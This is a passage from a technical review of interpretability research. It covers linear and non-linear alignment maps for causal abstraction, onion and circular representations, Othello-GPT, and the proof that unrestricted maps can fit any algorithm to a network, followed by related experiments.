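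Makelov and colleagues had already conceded this in 2023. They called the distinction between the toy network's directions "artificial" and used it only to explain the idea. They also accepted that the MLP in GPT-2 small might contain two subspaces that carry the name order and cancel each other out, as the sum and difference of the first two neurons do in the toy network. Patching one subspace would then disrupt the cancellation. On this reading the pathway is in use, because both subspaces are active on every input even though their total is zero.

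Makelov and colleagues replied that a language model has parts that the toy network lacks. A rotation that exchanged the true and false directions in GPT-2 small would have to mix the MLP's inner activations with the residual stream that bypasses it. They admitted that if researchers may mix components freely, calling the MLP direction illusory becomes "much more tenuous", but they gave two reasons for keeping components separate. First, attention heads and MLPs have tended to do different kinds of work in the networks studied so far. Second, it would be strange for so many layers to have learned exact cancellation, whereas their construction predicts a suitable direction in any MLP at the right place, even one with random weights.

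The second reason is stronger because it doesn't assume that components are natural units. If training had produced two cancelling signals, random weights should not do just as well. The word "illusion" therefore fits the GPT-2 result when the aim is to learn how the model normally identifies the name, but not when it is to catalogue every way of controlling the model. Wu and colleagues can reasonably pursue the second aim, but a claim that a network implements an algorithm is usually about how the network normally works.

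Makelov and colleagues recommended running searches like DAS in the residual stream, where no signal at that token position can bypass the patch, and checking which components write to and read from any direction found. Neither precaution concerns the map's flexibility. The misleading maps here were already rotations with a single direction assigned to the variable, about as restricted as a linear alignment map can be without aligning the variable with individual neurons.

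## Representations that linear subspaces miss

Restricting alignment maps to linear subspaces did not prevent misleading patches in GPT-2 small. The restriction can also miss variables that a network stores in a way no linear subspace captures. The clearest known case comes from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and update a single hidden state at each step. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and repeat them in order.

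### Three guesses about a memory task

When the input ends, the hidden state has to contain every token and its position, so the obvious algorithm has one variable per position. Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position has its own linear subspace. To test this, they used a version of DAS that also learns which coordinates belong to which position. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network repeated the whole sequence with exactly the right tokens replaced. The interventions worked in networks with 512 or 1,024 neurons but never in those with 48 or 64, even though the small networks do the task well.

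Their second guess was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. During repetition, the network receives each token it outputs as its next input, so it could find the stored pair that begins with that token and output the second token. This guess explained the networks with 256 neurons and partly explained those with 128, but did not explain the smallest ones.

The third guess came from the networks' gates, which control how much of each new token enters each neuron. In a network with 1,024 neurons, different gates shut sharply at different positions, which reserves some neurons for each position. In a network with 64 neurons, all the gates close gradually and together, so every token enters the same neurons, each at a smaller scale than the last. Csordás and colleagues called this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the token with the largest scale before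 it can reach the next.

| Neurons | Accuracy on the task | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The last three columns give the accuracy of interventions based on each guess. Using magnitudes is useful in a small network because it reduces the number of directions needed. Giving each of 30 tokens a separate direction in each of nine positions would require 270 directions in a space of 48 or 64 dimensions, while an onion representation needs only 30.

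### An onion with two tokens

Csordás and colleagues also built a toy model in which each token enters at 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. Suppose there are two neurons and two tokens, A and B. A adds to the first neuron and B to the second, at full strength if the token comes first and at 0.4 times that strength if it comes second.

| Sequence | Hidden state | First neuron minus second |
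|---|---|---|
| AA | (1.4, 0) | 1.4 |
| AB | (1, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| BA | (0.4, 1) | −0.6 |
| BB | (0, 1.4) | −1.4 |

To repeat AB, the network outputs A, the token with the larger value. It then subtracts A at full strength, which leaves (0, 0.4), and outputs B. Any factor below 0.5 works for sequences of any length, because the later tokens' values then add up to less than the current token's value.

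D is the difference in the last column. The network's output depends only on D, and the network repeats AB whenever D is between 0 and 1. A linear probe can read the first token from the sign of D, but it can't read the second, which alternates between A and B down the column.

A linear interchange intervention fails too. The four hidden states lie on one line, so swapping any linear subspace moves D some fixed fraction of the way from the base's value to the source's. Suppose the swap should replace only the second token, and the base is AA:

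- With the source AB, D starts at 1.4 and moves towards 0.6. It has to end below 1, so the swap must cover more than half the distance.
- With the source BB, D starts at 1.4 and moves towards −1.4. It has to stay above 0, so the swap must cover less than half the distance.

No fraction satisfies both conditions. But someone who knows the scales can easily make either edit by moving a different distance in the same direction. Adding 0.4 × (B − A), which is (−0.4, 0.4), turns AA into AB, and adding B − A turns AA into BA.

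### Whether the intervention found the code or supplied it

A flexible map might compute the variable itself, so each non-linear success needs a check that the network was doing the work. The magnitude-based intervention has the same form as the edit in the toy model:

h′ = h + s (e_new − e_old)

The intervention learns a vector e for each token and a formula that gives the scale s for each position (in the full version, each neuron has its own scale). It takes the old token from the input sequence, so it doesn't need to decode it from the hidden state. The intervention can therefore do little of the network's computation itself. When Csordás and colleagues held constant the terms that make the scale shrink with position, accuracy fell to 21%.

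They also checked whether DAS simply works badly on small networks. They trained other networks that don't receive their own outputs during repetition and so can't peel an onion. In those with 64 neurons, the subspaces DAS found for pairs of tokens reached an accuracy of 0.95, while the magnitude-based intervention reached 0.41. DAS can therefore find linear subspaces in a network of this size when they exist, and the magnitude-based intervention can't fit every network.

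The onion intervention also fits some networks that it shouldn't. Its accuracy is 0.94 with 1,024 neurons, where each position has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the intervention can imitate the large networks' gates, which also close in order. Its success alone therefore doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation, and the case for one in the small networks depends equally on the failure of the linear maps there.

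An ordinary non-linear probe would also have missed the code, because extra flexibility helped little without the right hypothesis about how the code works. On the original 64-neuron networks, a linear probe recovered the full sequence 1% of the time and a multilayer probe 4%, but a probe designed to decode and remove one token at a time recovered it 97% of the time.

Onion representations suit only tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues did not look for them in transformers. They point out that language models also have to fit a huge number of features into relatively few dimensions. The nearest thing to a magnitude code in transformers comes from *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), whose tentative result suggests that a hidden state's length carries information about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree.

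### Circles

Lee and colleagues' survey lists the onion, circles and spirals found in language models as counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis. Whether they are all counterexamples depends on how the hypothesis is defined. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. The relevant test for causal abstraction is whether swapping a linear subspace can transfer the variable, and for circles it can.

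In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days are evenly spaced, Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, 0.62, so that coordinate alone doesn't distinguish them. Swapping both coordinates transfers the day correctly.

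Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible, meaning that no rotation and shift can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together. An earlier version of the paper was titled "Not all language model features are linear". After other researchers objected, Engels and colleagues agreed that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. The circles refute only the idea that every feature is a single direction, which DAS does not require.

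*Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" without moving six steps around its circle of months. Just before the MLP in layer 18, DAS located the starting month and the number of months to add in eight-dimensional subspaces, with IIA above 0.95. Just after that MLP, it located the answer with an IIA of about 1. But probes couldn't reliably find the circle of months at that token position until layers 22 to 25.

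Llama answered questions about months by adding ordinary numbers. August is the eighth month, and patching from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. Patching from the question about August into an addition problem made it answer 14 or, strangely, 114. Across such patches, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

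Llama uses circles for these sums, but the circles represent numbers rather than months. For a period T, a number n has the coordinates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). With a period of 10, the number 14 is at the same point as 4 and 24, and circles with other periods help to tell these numbers apart. The model's periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 coincide on every circle. This may explain the strange answers. A researcher looking for the circle of months would have found it at the token that names the month, and could easily have credited it with a calculation that happens elsewhere. The linear search found where the calculation happens without relying on any assumption about circles.

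### Curved manifolds

A variable's representation can also follow a more complicated curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B similar questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the hidden states in layer 28 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's probabilities for the possible answers.

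Distances along the two curves agreed closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. With straight-line distances between hidden states instead, the correlations fell to 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. Moving the hidden state in small steps along the curve from one day to another took the model's answer through the days in order. When the steps followed a straight line, the answer jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle the model sometimes ranked unrelated words above the days.

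Here the map had little chance to produce the result by itself, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the first curve to hidden states from ordinary runs, without training it to change the output. They also searched for hidden states that would produce the natural sequence of answers, and recovered roughly the same curve.

Two more papers report similar results for other concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that moving a model's representations along a curve smoothly changes its descriptions of colours and temperatures. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied a model's estimate of the distribution behind a series of numbers. Moving the representation of this estimate in a straight line pushed the model's predictions far from any distribution of the right kind, while moving it along the curve kept them much closer.

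This is good evidence that curves matter for steering, where the researcher has to choose points between known values. It is much weaker evidence against linear alignment maps. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curve inside a 64-dimensional linear subspace, and an interchange intervention on that subspace copies a value that a real input produced, so it does not require choosing points between values. However, the curve may need many dimensions, and a swap that includes more dimensions is more likely to transfer other variables too.

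Some work on manifolds doesn't test causation. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey et al., 2026) groups the hidden states of nine models into non-linear clusters and uses the clusters to compare layers and models. It doesn't intervene on the clusters, so they may or may not correspond to anything the models use.

### Othello and the choice of variable

The best-known claim of a non-linear code in a transformer turned out differently. In the board game Othello, players capture discs by flipping them to their own colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever seeing a board. Non-linear probes could decode from its hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear probes did poorly. Interventions based on the non-linear probes changed the model's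 moves, which suggested that it used a non-linear representation of the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. In the layer where the probes did best, a linear probe scored 99.6% with these labels and 74.8% with colours, while a non-linear probe scored 98.7% with colours. On a network with random weights, a linear probe scored about 35%.

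Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of m and t has the right sign in all four cases, so a network that stores m and t along two directions encodes ownership linearly but colour non-linearly.

The recoding that made the equality circuit seem to contain E2 would work here too. If the alignment map kept t and replaced m with m × t, an algorithm with a variable for colour would reach perfect IIA.

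The interventions on Othello-GPT couldn't settle which variable it uses either. Nanda and colleagues compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on an altered board and found an average of 2.72 errors without any intervention. Editing through the non-linear probe reduced this to 0.12, and adding a single linear direction reduced it to 0.10. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which is better evidence for ownership. More recent work, including *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), starts from the linear account.

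The Othello case therefore differs from the onion case. A linear search for colour fails in Othello because the network seems to store a closely related variable, and choosing a better variable fixes the problem. In the onion case, linear maps failed even though the variables were the right ones.

### Candidates in pretrained language models

In a 2025 essay on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody knew of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. The circles and curves above are not counterexamples, since they lie in linear subspaces, but a few later results might be.

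One comes from a competition to locate variables in language models, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe. The only team to enter this part extended DAS in two ways. The simpler version passes the rotated coordinates through tanh, a function that squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The other adds a small neural network as well. The scores below are IIAs in percent, averaged over layers:

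| Variable | Model | DAS | With tanh | With a small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city's continent | Llama 3.1 | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| A city's country | Llama 3.1 | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| A city's language | Llama 3.1 | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Position of the right answer | Llama 3.1 | 77 | – | 81 |
| Position of the right answer | Qwen 2.5 | 78 | 78 | 81 |

The gains for cities are large, but the more flexible version did no better on cities than the simple one. Tanh didn't help with the carry variable in two-digit addition. Arad and colleagues warn that the map may have learned the variable itself, and call for more controls.

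It is also unclear whether the finished maps are non-linear. According to Arad and colleagues, the small network operates only while the map is being trained. If only an ordinary rotation remains afterwards, its higher scores show that DAS had missed a better linear subspace and are not evidence of a non-linear code.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) tests a safer approach on the same benchmark. It divides the space of hidden states into regions, each with its own local directions, and learns both without information about the variable. A supervised step then chooses which of these components to swap, so the map is much less able to compute the variable itself. The method beat other unsupervised methods and often came close to supervised ones. This makes local geometry promising to study, but it doesn't show that any variable lacks a linear subspace.

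Kim (2026) makes the most direct claim in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, reporting a non-linear causal feature in two pretrained models. The evidence is that a linear map trained in the same way did far worse, and that the non-linear map worked mainly in the middle layers. The first result doesn't show whether the non-linear map finds the feature or computes it, since extra flexibility would help in both cases. The second is better evidence that the map finds the feature, because a map that could compute anything from anything should work in every layer. But the map may have failed in the early layers only because the necessary information had not yet reached the token position where Kim intervened.

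A network with random weights would provide a stricter test, but Kim doesn't report one. Sutter and colleagues ran this test on another task, and their non-linear maps reached near-perfect IIA in untrained language models. What Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 still holds until a non-linear map succeeds on a trained model and fails on one with random weights, though most searches so far could have found only linear variables.

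## The 2025 proof that unrestricted maps fit any algorithm to any network

When a non-linear map succeeds, the map itself may be computing the variable. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, some map can almost always succeed this way, even if the network works nothing like the algorithm.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns an algorithm and a network that solve the same task. If five assumptions hold, the algorithm is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of the network. This means each layer has some alignment map, with coordinates assigned to the algorithm's variables, under which every permitted intervention gives the same output in the network as in the algorithm.

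The theorem doesn't cover setting a variable to an arbitrary number, but this matters little in practice because it does cover interventions that take their values from inputs, as interchange interventions do. The map is also fixed at the network's input and output. It leaves the inputs unchanged and always takes the output to be the answer the network gives the highest probability.

The five assumptions are:

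1. The possible inputs are countable, so someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without missing any.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different hidden states.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some hidden state makes the rest of the network give that answer, with no tie for first place.
4. The algorithm fits into the network. Each variable can have a neuron to itself, variables that depend on others can go in later layers, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
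5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

### Two algorithms in one network

A network with two hidden neurons can compute y = a AND b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. The neurons copy the inputs, so the hidden state (h1, h2) equals (a, b), and the network outputs 1 if h1 + h2 is more than 1.5 and 0 otherwise. An algorithm for the same task computes an inner variable, v = a AND b, and outputs it.

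Let the alignment map turn each hidden state into two latent coordinates. One holds v, and the other is a number that identifies the input, written here as 00, 01, 10 or 11.

| Latent coordinates | Where they arise | Hidden state | h1 + h2 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 00) | Input 00 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 01) | Input 01 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | Input 10 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
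| (1, 11) | Input 11 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 00) | Only after a swap | (2, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| (1, 01) | Only after a swap | (2, 3) | 5 | 1 |
| (1, 10) | Only after a swap | (3, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| (0, 11) | Only after a swap | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 |

The network's ordinary behaviour fixes the top four rows. No input produces the other four pairs, which arise only when v comes from one input and the identifying number from another. The network doesn't determine which hidden states these pairs correspond to, so we can choose any unused states that lead to the answers the algorithm requires.

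Suppose the base is 01 and the source is 11. The map turns their hidden states into (0, 01) and (1, 11), and copying v from the source into the base gives (1, 01). The inverse map turns this into (2, 3), and the network outputs 1, as the algorithm does. The outputs match for all 16 pairs of base and source, so IIA is 1.

This algorithm is easy to match because v is already the answer, so a linear map that swaps h1 + h2 would also score 1. The construction works equally well for an algorithm that the network doesn't follow. Let w = a OR b, and let the answer be 1 if w is 1 and a equals b. This algorithm also solves the task, because w is 1 and a equals b exactly when both bits are 1.

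We can now use w as the first coordinate and assign new hidden states to the pairs that arise only after a swap. The pair (1, 00) requires the answer 1, so we can map it to (2, 2). The pairs (0, 01), (0, 10) and (0, 11) require the answer 0, so we can map them to (−1, −1), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). IIA is again 1, although we haven't changed the network and it never computes whether at least one bit is 1.

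The map carries out every step of the OR algorithm instead. With base 00 and source 10, it first has to identify the two inputs and compute a OR b for each. After the swap, its inverse has to combine w = 1 with the fact that the base's bits are equal, which gives the answer 1, and output a state that produces that answer. The network only adds 2 and 2 and compares the total with 1.5.

### Why a linear map has less freedom

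No linear map can fit the OR algorithm to this network. With a linear alignment map, every swap has the form

h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where P is a matrix that depends on the map and on the coordinates assigned to the variable, but not on the inputs. Two swaps are enough to produce a contradiction:

- With base 00 and source 10, the difference between the states is (1, 0). The algorithm answers 1, so adding P(1, 0) must raise h1 + h2 from 0 to more than 1.5.
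- With base 11 and source 01, the difference is (−1, 0). The swap must therefore lower h1 + h2 by the same amount, from 2 to less than 0.5, and the network answers 0. But w is 1 for both inputs, so the algorithm still answers 1.

The unrestricted map avoids this conflict because it assigns a hidden state to each combination separately. A linear map uses the same matrix for every pair of inputs. For a layer with d neurons, that matrix has d² entries, however many inputs there are.

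Restricting the alignment map makes a false match harder to obtain, but not impossible. Geiger and colleagues had already found that linear maps raised IIA in very wide random networks, and Sutter and colleagues later showed in *Parasite Features* that even rotations can fit spurious features.

### The general construction

The full proof extends the table's method to the network layer by layer. Suppose a layer has three neurons and contains one variable, v.

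1. Assign one latent coordinate to v and leave the others free.
2. List all the hidden states that can occur in this layer before anyone swaps anything there. They are countable, so number them and give state n the coordinates (n, n, n). Any one coordinate now identifies the whole state.
3. Consider a swap that copies v's coordinate from state 7 into state 3, which gives (7, 3, 3). No state on the list has unequal coordinates, so this combination is still free. It also determines the algorithm's answer, since v comes from state 7 and everything else from state 3.
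4. Find an unused hidden state that makes the network give this answer, and let (7, 3, 3) stand for it. Do the same for every other combination, using a different hidden state each time.
5. Match up the remaining hidden states and coordinates so that the map is invertible, and go on to the next layer.

The numbering in step 2 is the simplest choice that works. The proof requires only that each coordinate take a different value for every state on the list. Applying the numbering literally to the AND task gives four combinations that inputs produce and twelve that arise only after a swap. The table has just four that arise only after a swap because its first coordinate holds only v.

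Step 4 requires enough unused states. Assumption 3 guarantees one state that leads to the required answer, and because networks are continuous, nearby states lead to it too. For example, if the network gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 and the next 0.3, the top answer stays ahead as long as each output probability changes by less than 0.15. Even a tiny region around the state contains uncountably many others, while the states on the list and the combinations created by swaps are only countable, so an unused state is always available.

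Each free coordinate identifies the whole state before the swap, so later layers can still recover the values of earlier variables and the map can compute the algorithm's next step.

### How plausible the assumptions are

Text satisfies the assumption of countable inputs because it consists of finite strings from a finite vocabulary. Digital images also satisfy it, because only finitely many exist at any given resolution. The hierarchical equality task in Sutter and colleagues' experiments has real numbers as inputs, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover it, although a computer can store only finitely many real numbers. If inputs varied continuously, their hidden states could fill the regions from which step 4 takes its unused states, leaving nowhere to send the new combinations.

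Large models easily satisfy the assumption that the algorithm fits into the network. A layer with 16 neurons has room for 15 variables, and language models have thousands of neurons per layer. However, the theorem does not cover algorithms with more successive steps than the network has layers.

The assumption that the network solves the task matters more, because the theorem is often summarized as applying to any network. An alignment map doesn't change a network's outputs by itself, so it can't correct wrong answers, and a network that makes mistakes fails the formal definition. But IIA measures only the network's outputs after swaps. In the general construction, every swap between different inputs creates a new combination, and the map can be chosen to set the answer for it. A network that can't do the task can therefore still reach an IIA of 1, as long as its later layers can produce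 the required answers. This is how non-linear maps could score almost perfectly on random networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

For a network that solves the task, the assumption about reachable answers nearly follows from the others. If "Mary" is the right answer to some sentence, that sentence's hidden states at every layer lead to "Mary". The assumption can fail only if a swap requires an answer that is never right for an ordinary input. For networks that don't solve the task, the assumption needs separate support.

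One possible obstacle is the output layer. A language model scores each token by multiplying the final hidden state by that token's weight vector. If there are more tokens than dimensions, one token's vector can lie inside the region that the others enclose, like a point inside a triangle. For any hidden state, some other token then scores higher. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 models for such tokens and found them in 13, all translation models. The affected tokens were mostly rare or noise.

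The layers before the output could also prevent the network from reaching some answers. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that the blocks of GPT-style transformers can produce any vector as output. Each block normalizes its input, processes it, and adds the result back to the original input. Normalization keeps the added part within bounds, while the original input can be arbitrarily large. Simple MLPs and attention layers without this arrangement don't generally have the property. Together, the two papers make the assumption plausible for language models, including random ones, but they don't quite prove it, because most such models normalize the final hidden state once more before scoring the tokens, which limits the states available.

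### Whether different inputs keep different hidden states

The remaining assumption is that different inputs never share a hidden state. Pimentel and colleagues also relied on it in their argument about probes. The construction fails without this assumption. If the network for the AND task stored only the sum a + b, the inputs 01 and 10 would have the same hidden state. No map could then recover a, so an algorithm whose inner variable is a copy of a would not fit.

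Many network layers can merge different inputs into the same output. ReLU, a common activation function, sets negative numbers to zero, so −1 and −2 both become 0. Sutter and colleagues proved a second theorem to show that such merging is unlikely. If a transformer's starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, then with probability 1, different inputs have different hidden states in every layer.

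The argument depends on a single random weight, w, drawn from a continuous distribution. Suppose that one entry of the hidden state is 1 for one input and 4 for another, and that an MLP adds 3w to the first and 5w to the second. The results are equal only if 1 + 3w = 4 + 5w, which requires w to be exactly −1.5, and the probability of that is zero. There are only countably many pairs of inputs, so the probability that at least one pair gives equal results is also zero.

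That result applies only before training, and to the hidden states at all token positions taken together. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) extended it to trained models and to the last token's hidden state alone. The proof treats the distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. With smooth activation functions, such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Some weights give the two prompts different hidden states, so the set of weights that give them the same hidden state has no volume. A step of gradient descent can't map a set of weights that has volume into one that has none, so training almost never produces weights that give both prompts the same hidden state.

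They also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any layer of the models they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They also reconstructed the exact text of 100 prompts from the hidden states of GPT-2 small.

These proofs treat numbers as infinitely precise, but rounding can merge states that are very close. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) reports no such collisions when the activations of Llama and Qwen models are rounded to 8 bits, and a small number, mostly in deeper layers, at 4 bits. Its proof does not cover ReLU networks or low-precision training. A few collisions would matter little for the theorem about alignment maps, since they would spoil only the swaps that involve the merged inputs.

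The proof also relies on slightly more than this assumption. If an algorithm has variables in several layers, the unused states chosen in an early layer must stay distinct in later layers, which doesn't follow from different inputs having different states. The map can usually avoid collisions because it has so many states to choose from, but a ReLU layer could send all the suitable states to a single point. Algorithms whose inner variables all belong to one layer do not have this problem.

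### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, as in the onion representations of small recurrent networks. If they allow every invertible map, they will find any algorithm that solves the task and fits into the network, as with the AND and OR algorithms. Between these extremes, more flexible maps tend to reach higher IIAs, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility a given gain in IIA justifies.

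The debate about probes had run into the same problem five years earlier, and interventions seemed to solve it because they test what a network uses. The theorem removes much of that advantage when the map is unrestricted, because such a map can both extract the variable and supply the state that produces the right answer. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made a similar argument about physical systems decades earlier.

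Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the type of alignment map case by case. Researchers with reason to believe that a feature is linear might use linear maps, while others may have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. This is sensible but gives little guidance, because evidence that a feature is linear often comes from experiments with linear maps.

The dilemma is also less secure than the theorem. The theorem shows that the family of all invertible functions is too large. It doesn't show that every non-linear family is too large, or that no principle could pick out a suitable one. It also doesn't support linear maps in particular. Linear maps fail to fit the OR algorithm, which shows that they are restrictive, but a restriction can exclude real variables as well as false ones. Geiger and colleagues' essay on computational explanation connects the choice of maps to which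 operations on a network may count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. That framing seems right, because a good restriction would then have to be justified by how the network works.

### Existence, learning and generalization

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. The map constructed in the proof moves only countably many hidden states and is discontinuous at each of them. The maps that researchers train by gradient descent are continuous, so they can't reproduce it exactly. They could still match it on a finite set of inputs, because in two or more dimensions a smooth invertible function can send any finite list of distinct points to any other such list of the same length.

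Such imitation becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. When Sutter and colleagues looked for the identity of x1 in a trained hierarchical equality network, a non-linear map reached an IIA above 0.99 with 1,000 training examples, but no more than 0.55 with 1.28 million. The hidden states still contained the information, since no two of the 1.28 million inputs they checked had the same one. But in the third layer, the closest hidden states were about 0.0003 apart for inputs with the same values of E1 and E2, compared with 0.015 for inputs with different values, so the map had to magnify very small differences to recover x1.

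A map that fits the training inputs may not work on new ones. If someone built the table for the AND task from only three of the four inputs, its entries wouldn't determine where to send the combinations that involve the fourth. Sutter and colleagues accordingly call the map in their proof a form of "extreme overfitting". The theorem alone therefore can't explain away a map's success on new inputs.

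The strength of that evidence depends on how new the inputs are. On indirect object identification, non-linear maps for random language models worked on sentences outside the training data, but failed when the people's names were also new.

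## Experiments with non-linear maps on trained, weak and random networks

The theorem doesn't show whether gradient descent can find a map that fits an algorithm to a network that doesn't implement it. To find out, Sutter and colleagues tested identity, linear and non-linear alignment maps. The non-linear maps were reversible residual networks (RevNets), which always have an inverse.

### A neural network as an alignment map

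An ordinary neural network would make a poor alignment map because it may send two hidden states to the same place. Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, designed a network that can't do this. Their purpose was to save memory when training image classifiers, since a computer needn't store a layer's activations if it can recover them from the next layer's. Each RevNet layer splits its input into two halves, u and v, and computes

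u′ = u + F(v)

v′ = v + G(u′)

F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting in the opposite order recovers the input:

v = v′ − G(u′)

u = u′ − F(v)

Suppose F squares its input, G doubles it, u is 3 and v is 2. Then u′ = 3 + 4 = 7 and v′ = 2 + 14 = 16. Inverting the layer gives v = 16 − 14 = 2 and then u = 7 − 4 = 3. Squaring has no inverse, since 2 and −2 both give 4, but inverting the layer only requires running F forwards.

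Sutter and colleagues controlled the map's complexity through its depth (the number of layers) and width (the number of units inside F and G). Even a large RevNet can magnify differences in one direction only by shrinking them in another, because each step preserves volume.

### Hierarchical equality

The first network had three layers of 16 neurons, and each of the four objects was a list of four random numbers. After training, it was right more than 99% of the time. Sutter and colleagues tested the same three algorithms as Geiger and colleagues. The inner variables are both equalities (E1 and E2) in the first algorithm, E1 alone in the second, and the identity of x1 in the third. They trained each map on 1.28 million interventions, measured IIA on 10,000 new ones, and took the best of ten runs.

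With linear maps, IIA for the first two algorithms fell in the third layer, which suggested that the network had already merged the two equalities into an answer by that layer. With a RevNet of ten layers and width 16, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. This could mean that the third layer still stores the two equalities in a non-linear form, or that the RevNet reconstructs them from whatever information remains.

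In a network with random weights, the most complex maps exceeded 80% IIA for the algorithm with both equalities, even in the first layer, so the map itself must have done most of the computation. Later layers of untrained networks were easier to fit than earlier ones, the reverse of the pattern found with linear maps in trained networks.

Sutter and colleagues also varied the map's size. On the trained network, a single-layer RevNet reached higher IIA when it was wider or when each variable had more coordinates. When they repeated the search at different points in training, simpler maps gradually caught up with complex ones. Training therefore reduced the complexity needed for a good match, which a single score from a powerful map would not show.

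### The algorithm that no map could fit

For the algorithm that stores x1, IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. The theorem doesn't predict this failure, but it also doesn't guarantee that a search for a map will succeed. Sutter and colleagues thought their RevNet was too small, because it could fit 1,000 training examples but not 1.28 million. Both scores were measured on the training examples, so the RevNet may have only memorized the 1,000.

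To see why the larger problem was so hard, they measured the smallest distances between hidden states:

| Layer | Closest pair with the same E1 and E2 | Closest pair with different E1 or E2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 | 2 |
| First | 0.00057 | 0.011 | 19 |
| Second | 0.00045 | 0.012 | 27 |
| Third | 0.00033 | 0.015 | 45 |

With each layer, the differences that a map for x1 needs shrink relative to those that a map for E1 can use. A map for x1 also has to preserve four real numbers accurately enough to compare them with x2 from the base input, whereas a map for E1 only has to preserve one true-or-false value.

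Results from earlier in training fit this account. In the first half of a shorter training run, the maps partly matched x1, especially in the third layer, but the match faded in the second half. This makes the explanation credible, though Sutter and colleagues don't report the direct test, which would be to find a much larger RevNet that succeeds on all 1.28 million examples. If they are right about capacity, the failure shows only that RevNets of this size can't fit every algorithm, and the network may still have a variable for x1.

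### Networks trained to use a known algorithm

Nobody knows for certain which algorithm an ordinary trained network uses, so a high IIA is hard to check. Sutter and colleagues therefore chose an algorithm and trained networks to use it. The task involves three equalities, A, B and C, and the answer is True if A and B hold or B and C hold. Two algorithms, And-Or-And and And-Or, always give the right answer. The first stores "A and B" and "B and C", and the second stores "B" and "A or C".

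During training, they swapped fixed groups of neurons in the second of three layers and adjusted the network's weights until the outputs matched the chosen algorithm. Each variable had 12 of the layer's 24 neurons. They then froze the network and searched it for both algorithms.

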